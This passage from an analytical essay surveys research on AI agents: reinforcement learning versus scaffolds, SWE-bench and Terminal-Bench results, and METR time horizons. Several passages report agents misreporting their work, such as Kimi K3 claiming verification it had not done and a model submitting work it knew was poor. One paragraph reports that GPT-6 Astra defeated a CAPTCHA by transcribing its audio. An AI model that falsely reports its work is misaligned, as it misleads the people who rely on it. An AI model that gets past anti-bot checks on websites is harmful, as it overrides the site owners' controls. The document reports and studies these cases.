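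All of this concerned problems that a model answers in one go. Yue and colleagues suggested that training through many exchanges with an environment might overcome the limit. Zhu and colleagues later found that it did on four interactive tasks, where the trained models stayed ahead of their base models however many attempts the researchers allowed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disputes the original conclusion, arguing that a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond its base even in reasoning.

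Zhu and colleagues have an explanation that makes the two sets of findings less contradictory. They examined jobs on a command line and found that the trained model's individual actions were mostly ones that the untrained model might also have chosen. Complete trajectories were another matter. The logarithm of the ratio between the trained and untrained models' probabilities reached about 228 for successful trajectories by the trained model, which makes them roughly 10⁹⁹ times more probable under that model. (The figure refers to the exact wording, so the untrained model could still get the same result in other words.)

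Under the recovery formula, an agent that errs at 10% of its steps and never recovers would complete a 200-step task about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If it learned to recover from 90% of its errors, it would succeed 13% of the time. The agent might already have been able to take every necessary action before it learned to recover.

For short problems, the evidence favours Yue and colleagues' view that training mostly makes existing ability reliable. For long tasks, the distinction between making an ability reliable and adding a new one matters much less in practice. A user who wants an appointment moved needs the first attempt to work. Nobody can run a billion attempts, and even 256 would help only if something could pick out the right one.

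### Whether 78 demonstrations are enough

If language models already have most of the ability, a small amount of training might be enough to bring it out. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025; not the Xiao who wrote about AutoGPT) claim in *LIMI* that 78 well-chosen demonstrations do better than 10,000 ordinary ones. They used imitation, without reinforcement learning.

Sixty of the 78 tasks came from professional developers and researchers, and GPT-5 wrote the other 18 from changes to popular software projects. Four doctoral students worked through each task with GPT-5 until they succeeded, and recorded everything, including errors and how they recovered. The average trajectory was 42,400 tokens long and the longest was 152,000. The data came to about 3.3 million tokens in total, so the count of 78 tasks is slightly misleading.

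The team trained GLM-4.5, an open-weight model with 355 billion parameters, on these records and tested it on AgencyBench. This benchmark has ten multi-part tasks, such as building a board game with a computer opponent. They also trained copies of GLM-4.5 on three existing data sets:

| Training data | Demonstrations | AgencyBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 45.1% |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5% |
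| CC-Bench | 260 | 29.2% |
| AFM, web tasks | 7,610 | 36.7% |
| AFM, coding tasks | 10,000 | 47.8% |

The paper's claimed "53.7% improvement" over training on 10,000 demonstrations is relative. The absolute difference is 25.7 percentage points, which is still large. But two of the three alternatives made GLM-4.5 worse than no extra training, so they are weak baselines. The evaluation also has only ten tasks, which come from the same two kinds of work as the demonstrations, software development and research.

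The gain may depend heavily on the scaffold. The team recorded the demonstrations in a program called SII CLI and also used it for the tests. On seven other benchmarks run in SII CLI, the LIMI model averages 45.6% and the original GLM-4.5 averages 42.1%. (The paper's averages of 57.2% and 43.0% include AgencyBench.) The team reported averages of 50.0% and 48.7% on the same seven benchmarks without SII CLI. So both models did worse on these benchmarks with the scaffold, and the training made little difference without it. The 78 demonstrations probably taught the model partly how to work in SII CLI on this type of task.

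GLM-4.5's developers had also built it for reasoning, coding and work as an agent, and it could already make tool calls reliably. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that the starting point matters. The same 78 demonstrations raised the score of a smaller model, GLM-4.5-Air, from 17.0% to 34.3%, still below the larger model's score before the extra training.

Other work supports a weaker version of the claim. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) reports that small, carefully chosen sets of trajectories can also produce software agents if the model already understands code and can use tools. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reviews earlier mathematics experiments by the research group behind LIMI and observes that the smallest sets of demonstrations worked best on larger models. By contrast, the Klear-AgentForge team trained a model to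 repair real software and found that its score kept rising as they added demonstrations. None of this work repeats LIMI's experiment.

A few dozen demonstrations can apparently redirect a model that has already been trained extensively as an agent. This is useful to someone who downloads such a model, but it is weak evidence of how much training ChatGPT would have needed in 2023.

### What the training costs

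No developer has published a full account of the cost of training a leading agent. The attempts are probably the largest expense, because each one produces so little information. One group of eight attempts by an agent like Kimi-Researcher would involve about 184 reasoning steps and 1,600 web addresses, and the reward would consist of only eight marks of right or wrong.

Longer tasks make this worse. Brilliantov and colleagues tested agents that spend 24 hours building machine-learning systems, with one graphics processor each. Eight attempts at one such task would take 192 processor-hours before the model's parameters changed. The researchers note that collecting and training on such trajectories takes so many resources that the approach is hard to scale. Just measuring the results, with three runs of each of the 75 tasks in the standard benchmark, takes 75 × 3 × 24 = 5,400 processor-hours.

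The model also has to fit on the hardware. Moonshot needed about 6 terabytes of memory to hold K2's trillion parameters and the adjustments to them, which it spread over 256 processors. A small model is much easier to handle. Zhu and colleagues, at universities and a research institute, trained one with 4 billion parameters.

Outsiders also have trouble getting practice tasks. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), which describes an attempt to build small agents from synthetic tasks, reports that such tasks form the core of agent training at Moonshot, DeepSeek and other developers of open-weight models. These companies do not release the tasks or explain in detail how to make them. But the environments in which agents practise are becoming easier to get. In July 2026 Moonshot and a partner released AgentENV, the sandbox system behind Kimi K3, as free software, according to Open Source For You's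 *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Using a trained agent costs far less than making one, and the cost of use can fall quickly. When OpenAI launched Deep Research, it called the agent "very compute intensive" and limited Pro subscribers to 100 queries a month. Less than twelve weeks later, OpenAI introduced a lighter version based on a smaller model, which let it raise the Pro limit to 250 and offer free users five queries a month.

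### Work that a program cannot mark

Reinforcement learning produced more competent agents than the scaffolds of 2023, and it was not hard for a well-funded company to copy. Kimi-Researcher appeared less than five months after Deep Research. The method is general in that the same training update works for mathematics, web searches and software. But it involves far more than putting ChatGPT in a wrapper, and developers can use it only where they can score the result.

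OpenAI warned that Deep Research could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumours and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. One might expect these weaknesses from this kind of training, because checking the final answer hardly tests either skill. An agent that relies on a rumour that happens to be true still gets the full reward. A rubric can also score sources and confidence, but then the reward depends on how well the grader judges them, and a model may learn to satisfy the grader without getting better at assessing sources or conveying uncertainty.

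Scoring each step would help if the scores were accurate. In FrozenLake, where a program can calculate the exact value of every move, Zhu and colleagues found that these scores largely fixed the trained agent's weakness when it had few steps. On a test of tool use with no exact scores, two methods that estimate the value of individual steps did about as well as plain GRPO. The researchers had more success with the simpler method of varying the number of steps allowed during training, so that the agent could not always count on having time to fix its mistakes.

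Training an agent to deal with customers and suppliers over several weeks is harder still. The outcome arrives late, depends on many things besides the agent's actions, and may have no agreed score. A developer also cannot repeat the same month with the same customer eight times. Simulated customers can be used instead, as they were for K2, but then the agent's skill in the real job depends on how closely the simulated customers resemble real ones.

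## What the scaffold adds when the model is held fixed

Any programmer can write a scaffold, but few people can train a leading model with reinforcement learning. METR's 2024 experiment suggested that work on the scaffold improved GPT-4's performance little beyond that of a plain loop. Since then, Anthropic, OpenAI and others have released elaborate scaffolds as products, and several teams have run the same model in more than one of them. Some found almost no difference, while others found that a new scaffold moved a model's score by 20 or 30 percentage points.

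### Fixing real software

SWE-bench tests agents on real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects on GitHub. The agent receives the report or request with the project's code, and has to find where the change belongs and edit the files. Hidden tests then check whether the change works. Most published results use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems chosen to exclude vague descriptions and broken tests.

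In 2024 John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-agent, a scaffold that changed the commands available to the model but not the model itself. The ordinary command line suits people, who can print a 3,000-line file and skim it, but an agent that prints the same file fills much of its context window. The command line also gives no warning that an edit has ruined a Python file's indentation until somebody runs the file. SWE-agent gave the model its own commands for navigating a project and for viewing and editing files, with feedback on the result. The redesign substantially raised an unchanged model's score, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, June 2026), a survey of agents and scaffolds.

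The survey also collects public results on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 23.2% of the problems in SWE-agent and 38.8% in Agentless, a program that always locates the fault, writes a repair and tests it, in that order. The model fills in each step but never chooses the next one, so Agentless isn't an agent. GPT-4o solved 78 more problems when the program set the steps than when the model had to decide what to do, which counts against the idea that a competent agent was easy to make from that model.

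SWE-agent's successor, mini-SWE-agent, instead removes almost everything except the loop. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding scaffolds and found this one the smallest, at roughly 100 lines of Python. It has one loop, one prompt template and one tool, which runs commands. It keeps the full history of the run without shortening it, and stops at a limit on cost or steps.

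In this scaffold, the score rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. OpenHands, which adds a file editor, a web browser and an interactive Python session, reached 77.6% with Opus 4.5, fixing four more of the 500 bugs than mini-SWE-agent. The table compares mini-SWE-agent with the best of the larger scaffolds in the survey, excluding those that companies keep private.

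| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Best larger scaffold | Difference in points | Share of mini-SWE-agent's failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 0.8 | 3% |

The difference in points shrinks with every model, partly because a better model leaves fewer failures to remove. The last column adjusts for this by giving the share of failures removed, which drops sharply only for Opus 4.5. Even that drop is uncertain, because mini-SWE-agent's 76.8% came from a run with extended reasoning. At a medium setting it scored 74.4%, and compared with that score, OpenHands would have removed about 12% of the failures. Guo and colleagues warn that the public results differ in such settings and are not a controlled experiment.

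OpenAI reported in February 2026 that models had been trained on some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and that many of the hardest ones had tests that rejected correct solutions. In September Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed". The two faults OpenAI found could make scaffolds look more alike than they are. A model that has memorized a fix needs little help from its scaffold to find it, and a test that rejects correct solutions will reject them whichever scaffold is used.

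Companies have other reasons to build larger scaffolds. Barbaste and colleagues find that products differ from the 100-line loop mostly in safety, recovery, cost control and room for extensions. Claude Code has 43 tools. Codex has rules about which commands may run, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox on three operating systems. None of the eleven scaffolds finds code by comparing embeddings, the method AutoGPT used to retrieve its memories. They rely on ordinary text search and similar tools.

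### Elaborate scaffolds against plain loops

METR measures time horizons mostly in two scaffolds of its own, and people have asked whether its agents would do better in Claude Code or Codex. In February 2026, METR tested this on its own tasks, running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in a scaffold called Triframe. It then resampled the results many times and recalculated the time horizons each time. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than the ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. Codex had a longer one than Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests that Triframe may be better, but the difference is not statistically significant.

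Before every action, Triframe calls the model once for strategic advice, several times to propose actions, and several more times to rate the proposals. Codex is much closer to a ReAct loop. So for GPT-5, METR compared a fairly plain commercial loop with a more elaborate scaffold, and if either was better, it was the elaborate one. In preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better in Triframe than in the ReAct loop, while Opus 4.5 did better in the ReAct loop.

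METR tried to be fair to the commercial scaffolds. It re-scored answers that its program had rejected for stray spaces, and it gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, which barely changed the result. The trajectories suggest that these scaffolds were also handicapped by having no user, since programmers normally check on them as they work. GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a report that offered to save the changes "if you want". In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, noticed at step four that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. The results therefore concern autonomous work. They also don't rule out a moderate difference between scaffolds, since time horizons are noisy.

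Brilliantov and colleagues, at the Swiss university EPFL and Apple, ran a more thorough experiment. They took their tasks from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model from a dataset and the top entries win medals. They gave every scaffold the same language model, hardware and time, and added one kind of component after another. Most of the tests used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model.

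At the bottom of the ladder, the model received a description of the data and returned a complete program as text. The scaffold ran the program and, if it crashed, sent back the error message. On the next rung, the model could read and write files, run commands, look at the data and debug its own work. Moving up to this rung had by far the largest effect in the study. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 improved greatly, and even Gemma 4, a much smaller model, did better.

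The researchers then chained many such sessions together over 24 hours, with four rules for choosing which earlier solution to work on next:

- always continue from the latest solution
- always continue from the one with the best score so far
- balance good solutions against ones that had received little attention
- start from nothing every time

The largest difference was between balancing and starting afresh, with balancing scoring 2.7 percentile points higher on the Kaggle leaderboards. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.4 to +6.6, so the true difference could be zero.

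Next they removed these rules. A single session ran for the whole 24 hours, and the scaffold did little more than prompt the model to continue whenever it stopped. This version, which they call Malena, won significantly more medals than any of the four search rules. Adding more agents to it didn't help:

| Version of Malena | Share of tasks with a medal | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% | 48–63% |
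| One agent that can delegate work to helpers | 45.2% | 38–55% |
| Three agents working separately | 52.4% | 43–62% |
| Three agents that send each other messages | 33.3% | 24–41% |

The three agents that could exchange messages did clearly worse than one agent alone. Sharing a machine may also have slowed them down, but the three agents that worked separately shared a machine too.

Brilliantov and colleagues also tested four published scaffolds built for this kind of work. On a wider set of 30 tasks with GLM 5.2, Malena won medals on 62.5% and the best of the four won them on 47.1%. None of the four significantly outperformed Malena with any leading model. The researchers knew their own scaffold better than the others, which may have biased the comparison, though they fixed faults in the others and tried different settings. They also cite Sghaier and colleagues, who compared 35 releases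 of software-engineering scaffolds on SWE-bench with a fixed model and found no significant improvement.

### Where the scaffold made a large difference

Other experiments appear to show the opposite. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on the first two levels of GAIA, the tedious questions on which AutoGPT had done badly. He published his hypotheses and most of his methods before collecting the data. The first scaffold was a ReAct loop. The second had the model write a plan without using any tools, then carry it out in a fresh prompt. The third used the model as a planner, an actor and a rater that could request revisions. Each agent had three attempts at each of 139 questions.

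The largest gap was for Claude Opus 4.7 at Level 2, where the best scaffold scored 28 percentage points higher than the worst. That figure excludes runs stopped by a software fault. The fault stopped about a fifth of Opus's Level 2 runs in the two planning scaffolds, and if those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points, because some of the stopped runs would have failed anyway.

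The tools are a bigger problem for the comparison. Both planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. The ReAct loop had neither, so its agent had to search by operating a browser. Many GAIA questions depend on finding a web page, so some of the 28 points may be due to the search tool. But the tools can't explain every difference between the scaffolds. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, did better at Level 1 in the scaffold with a separate plan than in the one with three roles, and those two had identical tools.

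Guo and colleagues found 20 models with results from at least three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with a public leaderboard. The median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code, its developer's own scaffold, and 76.4% in Meta-Harness, whose makers treat scaffold design as something for a program to optimise.

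Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, took newer models and tested 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, the two strongest models solved the following numbers:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| The developer's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 31 | 35 |

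Li and colleagues stress that the ranking reverses, with Claude ahead in OpenHands and GPT ahead in the other three scaffolds that ran both models. But they counted only one run per task. For two scores near 50% on 63 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about

√(2 × 0.25 / 63) = 8.9 percentage points.

Claude's 7.9-point lead in OpenHands could easily be luck. GPT's 30.2-point lead in PI and Claude's 27-point drop from OpenHands to PI are both too large to dismiss that way. So it isn't clear that Claude is ever the better model on these tasks, but changing the scaffold made it lose almost half of its successes.

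The trajectories point to mundane causes for some of the failures. PI, a lean scaffold with four tools, sets no time limit on commands by default. On two of the three benchmarks, 34 runs in PI ended with the agent waiting for a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra usually set its own time limits, which probably helps explain why it did so well there. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action. It stopped 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 was repeatedly calling the file editor without the required text.

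In one task, Kimi K3 had to move some text in a picture. It wrote a script for an image editor but left out the command to quit, so the editor kept waiting for input. In PI, the agent waited for the editor until the 40-minute deadline. In openJiuwen, the scaffold interrupted the editor after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then realized it had left out the quit command, found that the editor had already saved the picture, checked the picture and finished. In 2024, METR improved its LangChain agent by adding the same kind of time limit.

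Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested much smaller scaffold changes with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games whose rules the player has to discover. Scores depended on how few actions the agent took compared with people. Adding one instruction, which encouraged the agent to stop and report when it was in difficulty, raised the average score by 1.4 to 7.3 points. When the agent stopped, the scaffold only reminded it of its goal and let it continue. The agent still did worse than one in a scaffold written for these games. A script that restarted each lost game closed 34% to 60% of that gap. The agent already had the information it needed to restart games itself, but apparently did not use it reliably.

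### The same score for less money

Much of the argument that scaffolds matter is about cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) describes a system that tests agents on nine benchmarks, from airline customer service to scientific programming, and records the cost of each attempt. The first round covered nine models and 21,730 attempts, and cost about $40,000. Before that, at least four of these models had been tested in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

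Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a later version of the data, with 18 models, in the forum post *Just a Wrapper?*. Most of the scaffolds were built for one benchmark, and the researchers compared these specialised scaffolds with a single general-purpose one. In the strongest cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. The researchers estimate that AI progress cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold per year, so switching from the general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one in these cases would be worth roughly two years of progress.

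They also claim that scaffolds explain more of the variation in their data than models do. To test this, they first converted each score p to its logit,

ln(p / (1 − p)),

which gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale. A rise from 94% to 95% changes the logit by 0.19, while a rise from 50% to 51% changes it by only 0.04. They then predicted the logit from the price of the run and the benchmark, which accounted for 52% of the variation after an adjustment for the number of variables. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

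This finding is about how well an agent does for the money, so it doesn't show that scaffolds matter more than models for what an agent can do. Stronger models tend to cost more, and an equation that includes price counts some of their advantage as an effect of price. The finding also depends heavily on the one general-purpose scaffold used as the baseline, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge, because a weaker baseline would have made every specialized scaffold look better. The specialized scaffolds may also be so closely fitted to their benchmarks that they would do badly elsewhere.

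Rodionov cites a comparison with the opposite result. In Exgentic, Bandel and colleagues ran five general-purpose scaffolds, not tailored to the tasks, with five models on six benchmarks. The choice of model explained more of the variation in performance than the choice of scaffold, although the scaffold still mattered.

Large differences in cost are easy to explain, because the scaffold normally resends the whole history with every call. If each step adds t tokens, a run of n steps sends

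t + 2t + … + nt = t × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens in total. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the amount of text, though companies charge less for text that their systems have recently processed. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra made 2,560 calls in PI and 11,879 in DeepSeek Harness. According to Li and colleagues, PI cost $4.66 per task and solved 60.3%, while DeepSeek Harness cost $19.94 and solved 52.4%. That comes to about $7.70 per solved task in PI and $38 in DeepSeek Harness.

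Malena repeatedly sent its growing history back to the model over 24 hours and used about $12 of model time per run, compared with $2 for one of the published scaffolds it matched or beat. Brilliantov and colleagues point out that the graphics processor cost more than either, at $24 to $85 a day.

### Why the results seem to conflict

These studies compare different things. Brilliantov and colleagues measured the value of a loop with tools by letting a model run commands itself instead of returning a program as text. Their other experiments, like METR's, measured what further scaffolding adds to an agent that already has such a loop. The first effect can be very large while the second is close to zero. Gundlach and colleagues mainly measured value for money, which can change a hundredfold while accuracy stays the same.

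The way researchers summarise their results also matters. METR compared scaffolds in pairs, so its differences could come out in either direction. Starace, and Guo and colleagues, reported the gap between the best scaffold and the worst, which can never be negative. Suppose k scaffolds are equally good and each score has a random error with standard deviation s. The average gap between the highest and lowest scores is then

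- 1.13s for two scaffolds
- 1.69s for three
- 3.08s for ten

With an error of 3.5 points, three identical scaffolds would therefore show an average gap of about 6 points, the gap Starace found for GPT-5.5 at Level 2. The 28-point gap he found for Opus 4.7 is far too large to explain this way, and so are most of the gaps on Terminal-Bench 2.0. But public leaderboards have another bias, because developers can tune a scaffold to the benchmark before they submit it. METR, by contrast, had not tuned its scaffolds to any family of models.

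Some large gaps between scaffolds also come from faults in one of them. A missing time limit or an editor that a model keeps misusing can ruin an otherwise capable agent's attempt, as both did in some of Kimi K3's runs. Fixing such a fault may raise a score considerably, but a scaffold without the fault can't improve in the same way. This may partly explain why Li and colleagues found huge differences between scaffolds, while METR, which looked for technical faults in its runs and corrected them, found almost no difference.

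The evidence suggests that strong models need a scaffold that lets them run commands and see the results, which takes about a hundred lines of code. That code has to handle long output, commands that never finish, and errors, and the right way to do this differs between models. Adding planners, search rules or teams of agents doesn't reliably improve accuracy, although it can help a particular model on a particular task. Very long tasks may be an exception, because the scaffold then determines what the model can still see.

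### Whether training has replaced the scaffold

Brilliantov and colleagues hypothesize that elaborate scaffolds now add so little because developers have trained models to do what the scaffolds used to do. Scaffolds once had to run the program, read the error, record what had failed and choose what to try next, because a model could do none of this in a single reply. If they are right, elaborate scaffolds should still help models with less of this training and add little to the rest.

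Some of their results fit. Gemma 4, the weakest model in their comparison of published scaffolds, did slightly better with an elaborate scaffold than with Malena, though the difference could be due to chance. Direct access to files and commands also helped the final versions of DeepSeek V4 more than it helped the preview versions. The researchers take this as a sign that skill with tools matters more than model size. But they compared finished models and did not train any, so other differences between the models could be responsible.

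*How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (Jung and Son, 2026) reports a small experiment with a version of Battleship in which the player can ask questions about the ships and some of the information is false. A program that tracked the likely positions and always fired at the likeliest square won 27 of 54 games. When the program also looked one move ahead and chose when to ask questions, it won 40, without using a language model. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, won 42 with no such program. Llama 4 Scout, a large model without that kind of reasoning, won none. At least in this simple game, the reasoning model apparently did for itself what a programmer could otherwise have written into the scaffold.

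Starace tested the hypothesis more directly. He had predicted that the scaffold would matter less to more capable models, but Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the planning scaffolds at Level 2. However, he had switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money. A scaffold that asks for a written plan may have supplied some of the reasoning that the model would normally do before it acts, so the experiment leaves open whether elaborate scaffolds would help the same models with reasoning switched on.

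Li and colleagues did use high reasoning settings, and their results are mixed. GPT-6 Astra got its best score in PI, the leanest scaffold, on two of the three benchmarks, as the hypothesis predicts. But Claude Opus 5, also a leading model, did worse in PI than in any other scaffold on Terminal-Bench 4, so training had evidently not made it independent of its scaffold.

Training may instead fit a model to one particular scaffold. Li and colleagues cite a study called Polar, which used reinforcement learning to train the same model in several scaffolds. The model gained only 0.6 points in Qwen Code, its own developer's scaffold, but 22.6 in Codex. One explanation is that it could already use Qwen Code but had to learn to use Codex. Li and colleagues also cite a study by Kim and colleagues, in which agents trained in a minimal scaffold got much worse when the tools changed. LIMI's results also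 suggest that training can be specific to a scaffold, since its 78 demonstrations helped little outside the one in which the team recorded them.

This explanation seems incomplete, because models don't always do best with their own company's scaffold. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude Opus 5 on two of the three benchmarks, but Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra. A company may design its scaffold more for programmers working interactively than for high scores on autonomous tasks.

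Nobody in these studies ran the experiment that would settle the matter. It would take one model before and after its training as an agent, and test both versions in a plain loop and in an elaborate scaffold. If P and E are the scores in the two scaffolds, training has replaced the scaffold's work to the extent that

(E − P) after training < (E − P) before training.

The difference before training may not have been large. METR's work on scaffolds for GPT-4 produced a gain of 8 points, though that estimate is uncertain, and AutoGPT did worse than a plain loop. Agentless with GPT-4o is the clearest case of a scaffold making up for a model's weakness, and it did so by taking the decisions away from the model. So training probably replaced less than the hypothesis implies. Much of the old scaffolding never worked well, and better models have made it easier to do without.

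Neither training nor scaffolds have yet solved the problem of knowing when a task is finished. Li and colleagues read all 45 of the Terminal-Bench 4 tasks that Kimi K3 failed in openJiuwen. In 35 of them, the agent claimed in its final report that it had verified each requirement. OpenJiuwen prompts the agent to check its work again before it finishes, but this never changed the outcome in the cases the researchers compared closely, because the agent tended to repeat a faulty check.

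A scaffold can still strongly affect how persistently an agent pursues its goal. In one task, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated programs. In three scaffolds, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two of these scaffolds ended the run there. The third, OpenJiuwen, automatically sent a standard message twice, telling the agent to continue with the original task. The agent then installed a speech recogniser, transcribed the audio version of the test, passed it and completed the task.

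## How long a task agents can finish

A persistent agent can still fail, because a longer task gives it more chances to make a mistake that ruins the rest. LeCun has turned this worry into a general argument against language models. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, assumes that every token a model writes has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

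(1 − e)ⁿ.

LeCun calls this problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He had made the same case in a lecture at MIT in July (LeCun, 2023), while people were still trying out AutoGPT. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that he presented it again in September 2025.

The formula also applies to an agent's steps. An agent with a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step completes 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% of 100-step tasks and 0.7% of 500-step tasks. If real agents behave this way, better models will be able to finish longer tasks, but their success rate will still fall toward zero as tasks get longer, and it will be very hard to make them competent at goals that take people weeks.

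### Whether mistakes multiply

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions its three assumptions: that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that nothing can repair them. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

The assumption about repair makes the most difference. Miranda proposes a rival model in which a system moves between two states, on track and off track. Suppose that an agent on track goes off it with probability e at each step, and that an agent off track gets back with probability r. The chance that it is on track after n steps is

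r / (e + r) + [e / (e + r)] × (1 − e − r)ⁿ.

With e = 1% and r = 10%, this comes to 91% after both 100 and 1,000 steps. LeCun's formula gives 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. Miranda suggests checking which model better fits the success rates of real systems at different task lengths, but reports no results.

Most real tasks probably fall between the two, because an agent can repair most mistakes but not all, as in the dental example. Suppose one mistake in 50 is permanent. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps makes a permanent one on 0.02% of them, so it has an 82% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a permanent mistake. The chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but the rate depends only on the permanent mistakes.

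Long tasks can also be harder than they would be if an agent's errors were independent. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that developers can train a model to handle common questions, but that these are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts and the model may produce nonsense on the rest. An agent's own mistakes can create such unfamiliar prompts, which may be why AutoGPT did so badly on GAIA's longer questions.

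METR has some evidence that later agents cope better with errors. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) sorted failed runs by what went wrong. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failed runs, while o1 did so in 2 of 32. However, o1 gave up too early more often, in 16 of its failures compared with 8 of GPT-4's. The comparison is imperfect because o1 solved more of the tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. But it agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning mainly improved what agents did after an error.

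### Timing tasks on people

Counting steps is a poor way to compare tasks, because one agent may write a whole program in a single step and another may need thirty. Kwa and colleagues measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Their 170 tasks came from three sets:

- 66 single-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files
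- 97 tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours, such as working out from examples how to convert data between two formats and writing a program to do it (56 minutes)
- 7 machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each

METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours would give a length of two hours. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks.

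Each agent then attempted every task about eight times, and a program marked the results. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the successes and failures, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fit finds β, which determines how steeply success falls with length, and h, which is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. If β is 0.86, the agent succeeds at 80% of tasks a fifth as long as its horizon and at 20% of tasks five times as long.

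A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes new measurements, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. Solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on the problems at the same time. METR's typical example of a longer task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

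### From minutes to hours

METR has changed its measurements twice. In January 2026 it introduced a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR added tasks that take people longer and removed some that were flawed. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The table lists the three versions separately.

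| Model | Released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1, before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 5 min | 3.5 min | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 min | 60 min | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | | about 12 h |
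| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | | | at least 16 h |

The figures in the fourth column come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the one for Opus 4.6 is from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Comparing figures from different columns can be misleading. For example, GPT-5's horizon grew by 56% when METR changed the tasks. The correction could have lowered Opus 4.5's horizon from 5 hours 20 minutes to as little as 4 hours 16 minutes. Mythos Preview has only a lower bound because METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview was still the latest model on METR's page in August 2026.

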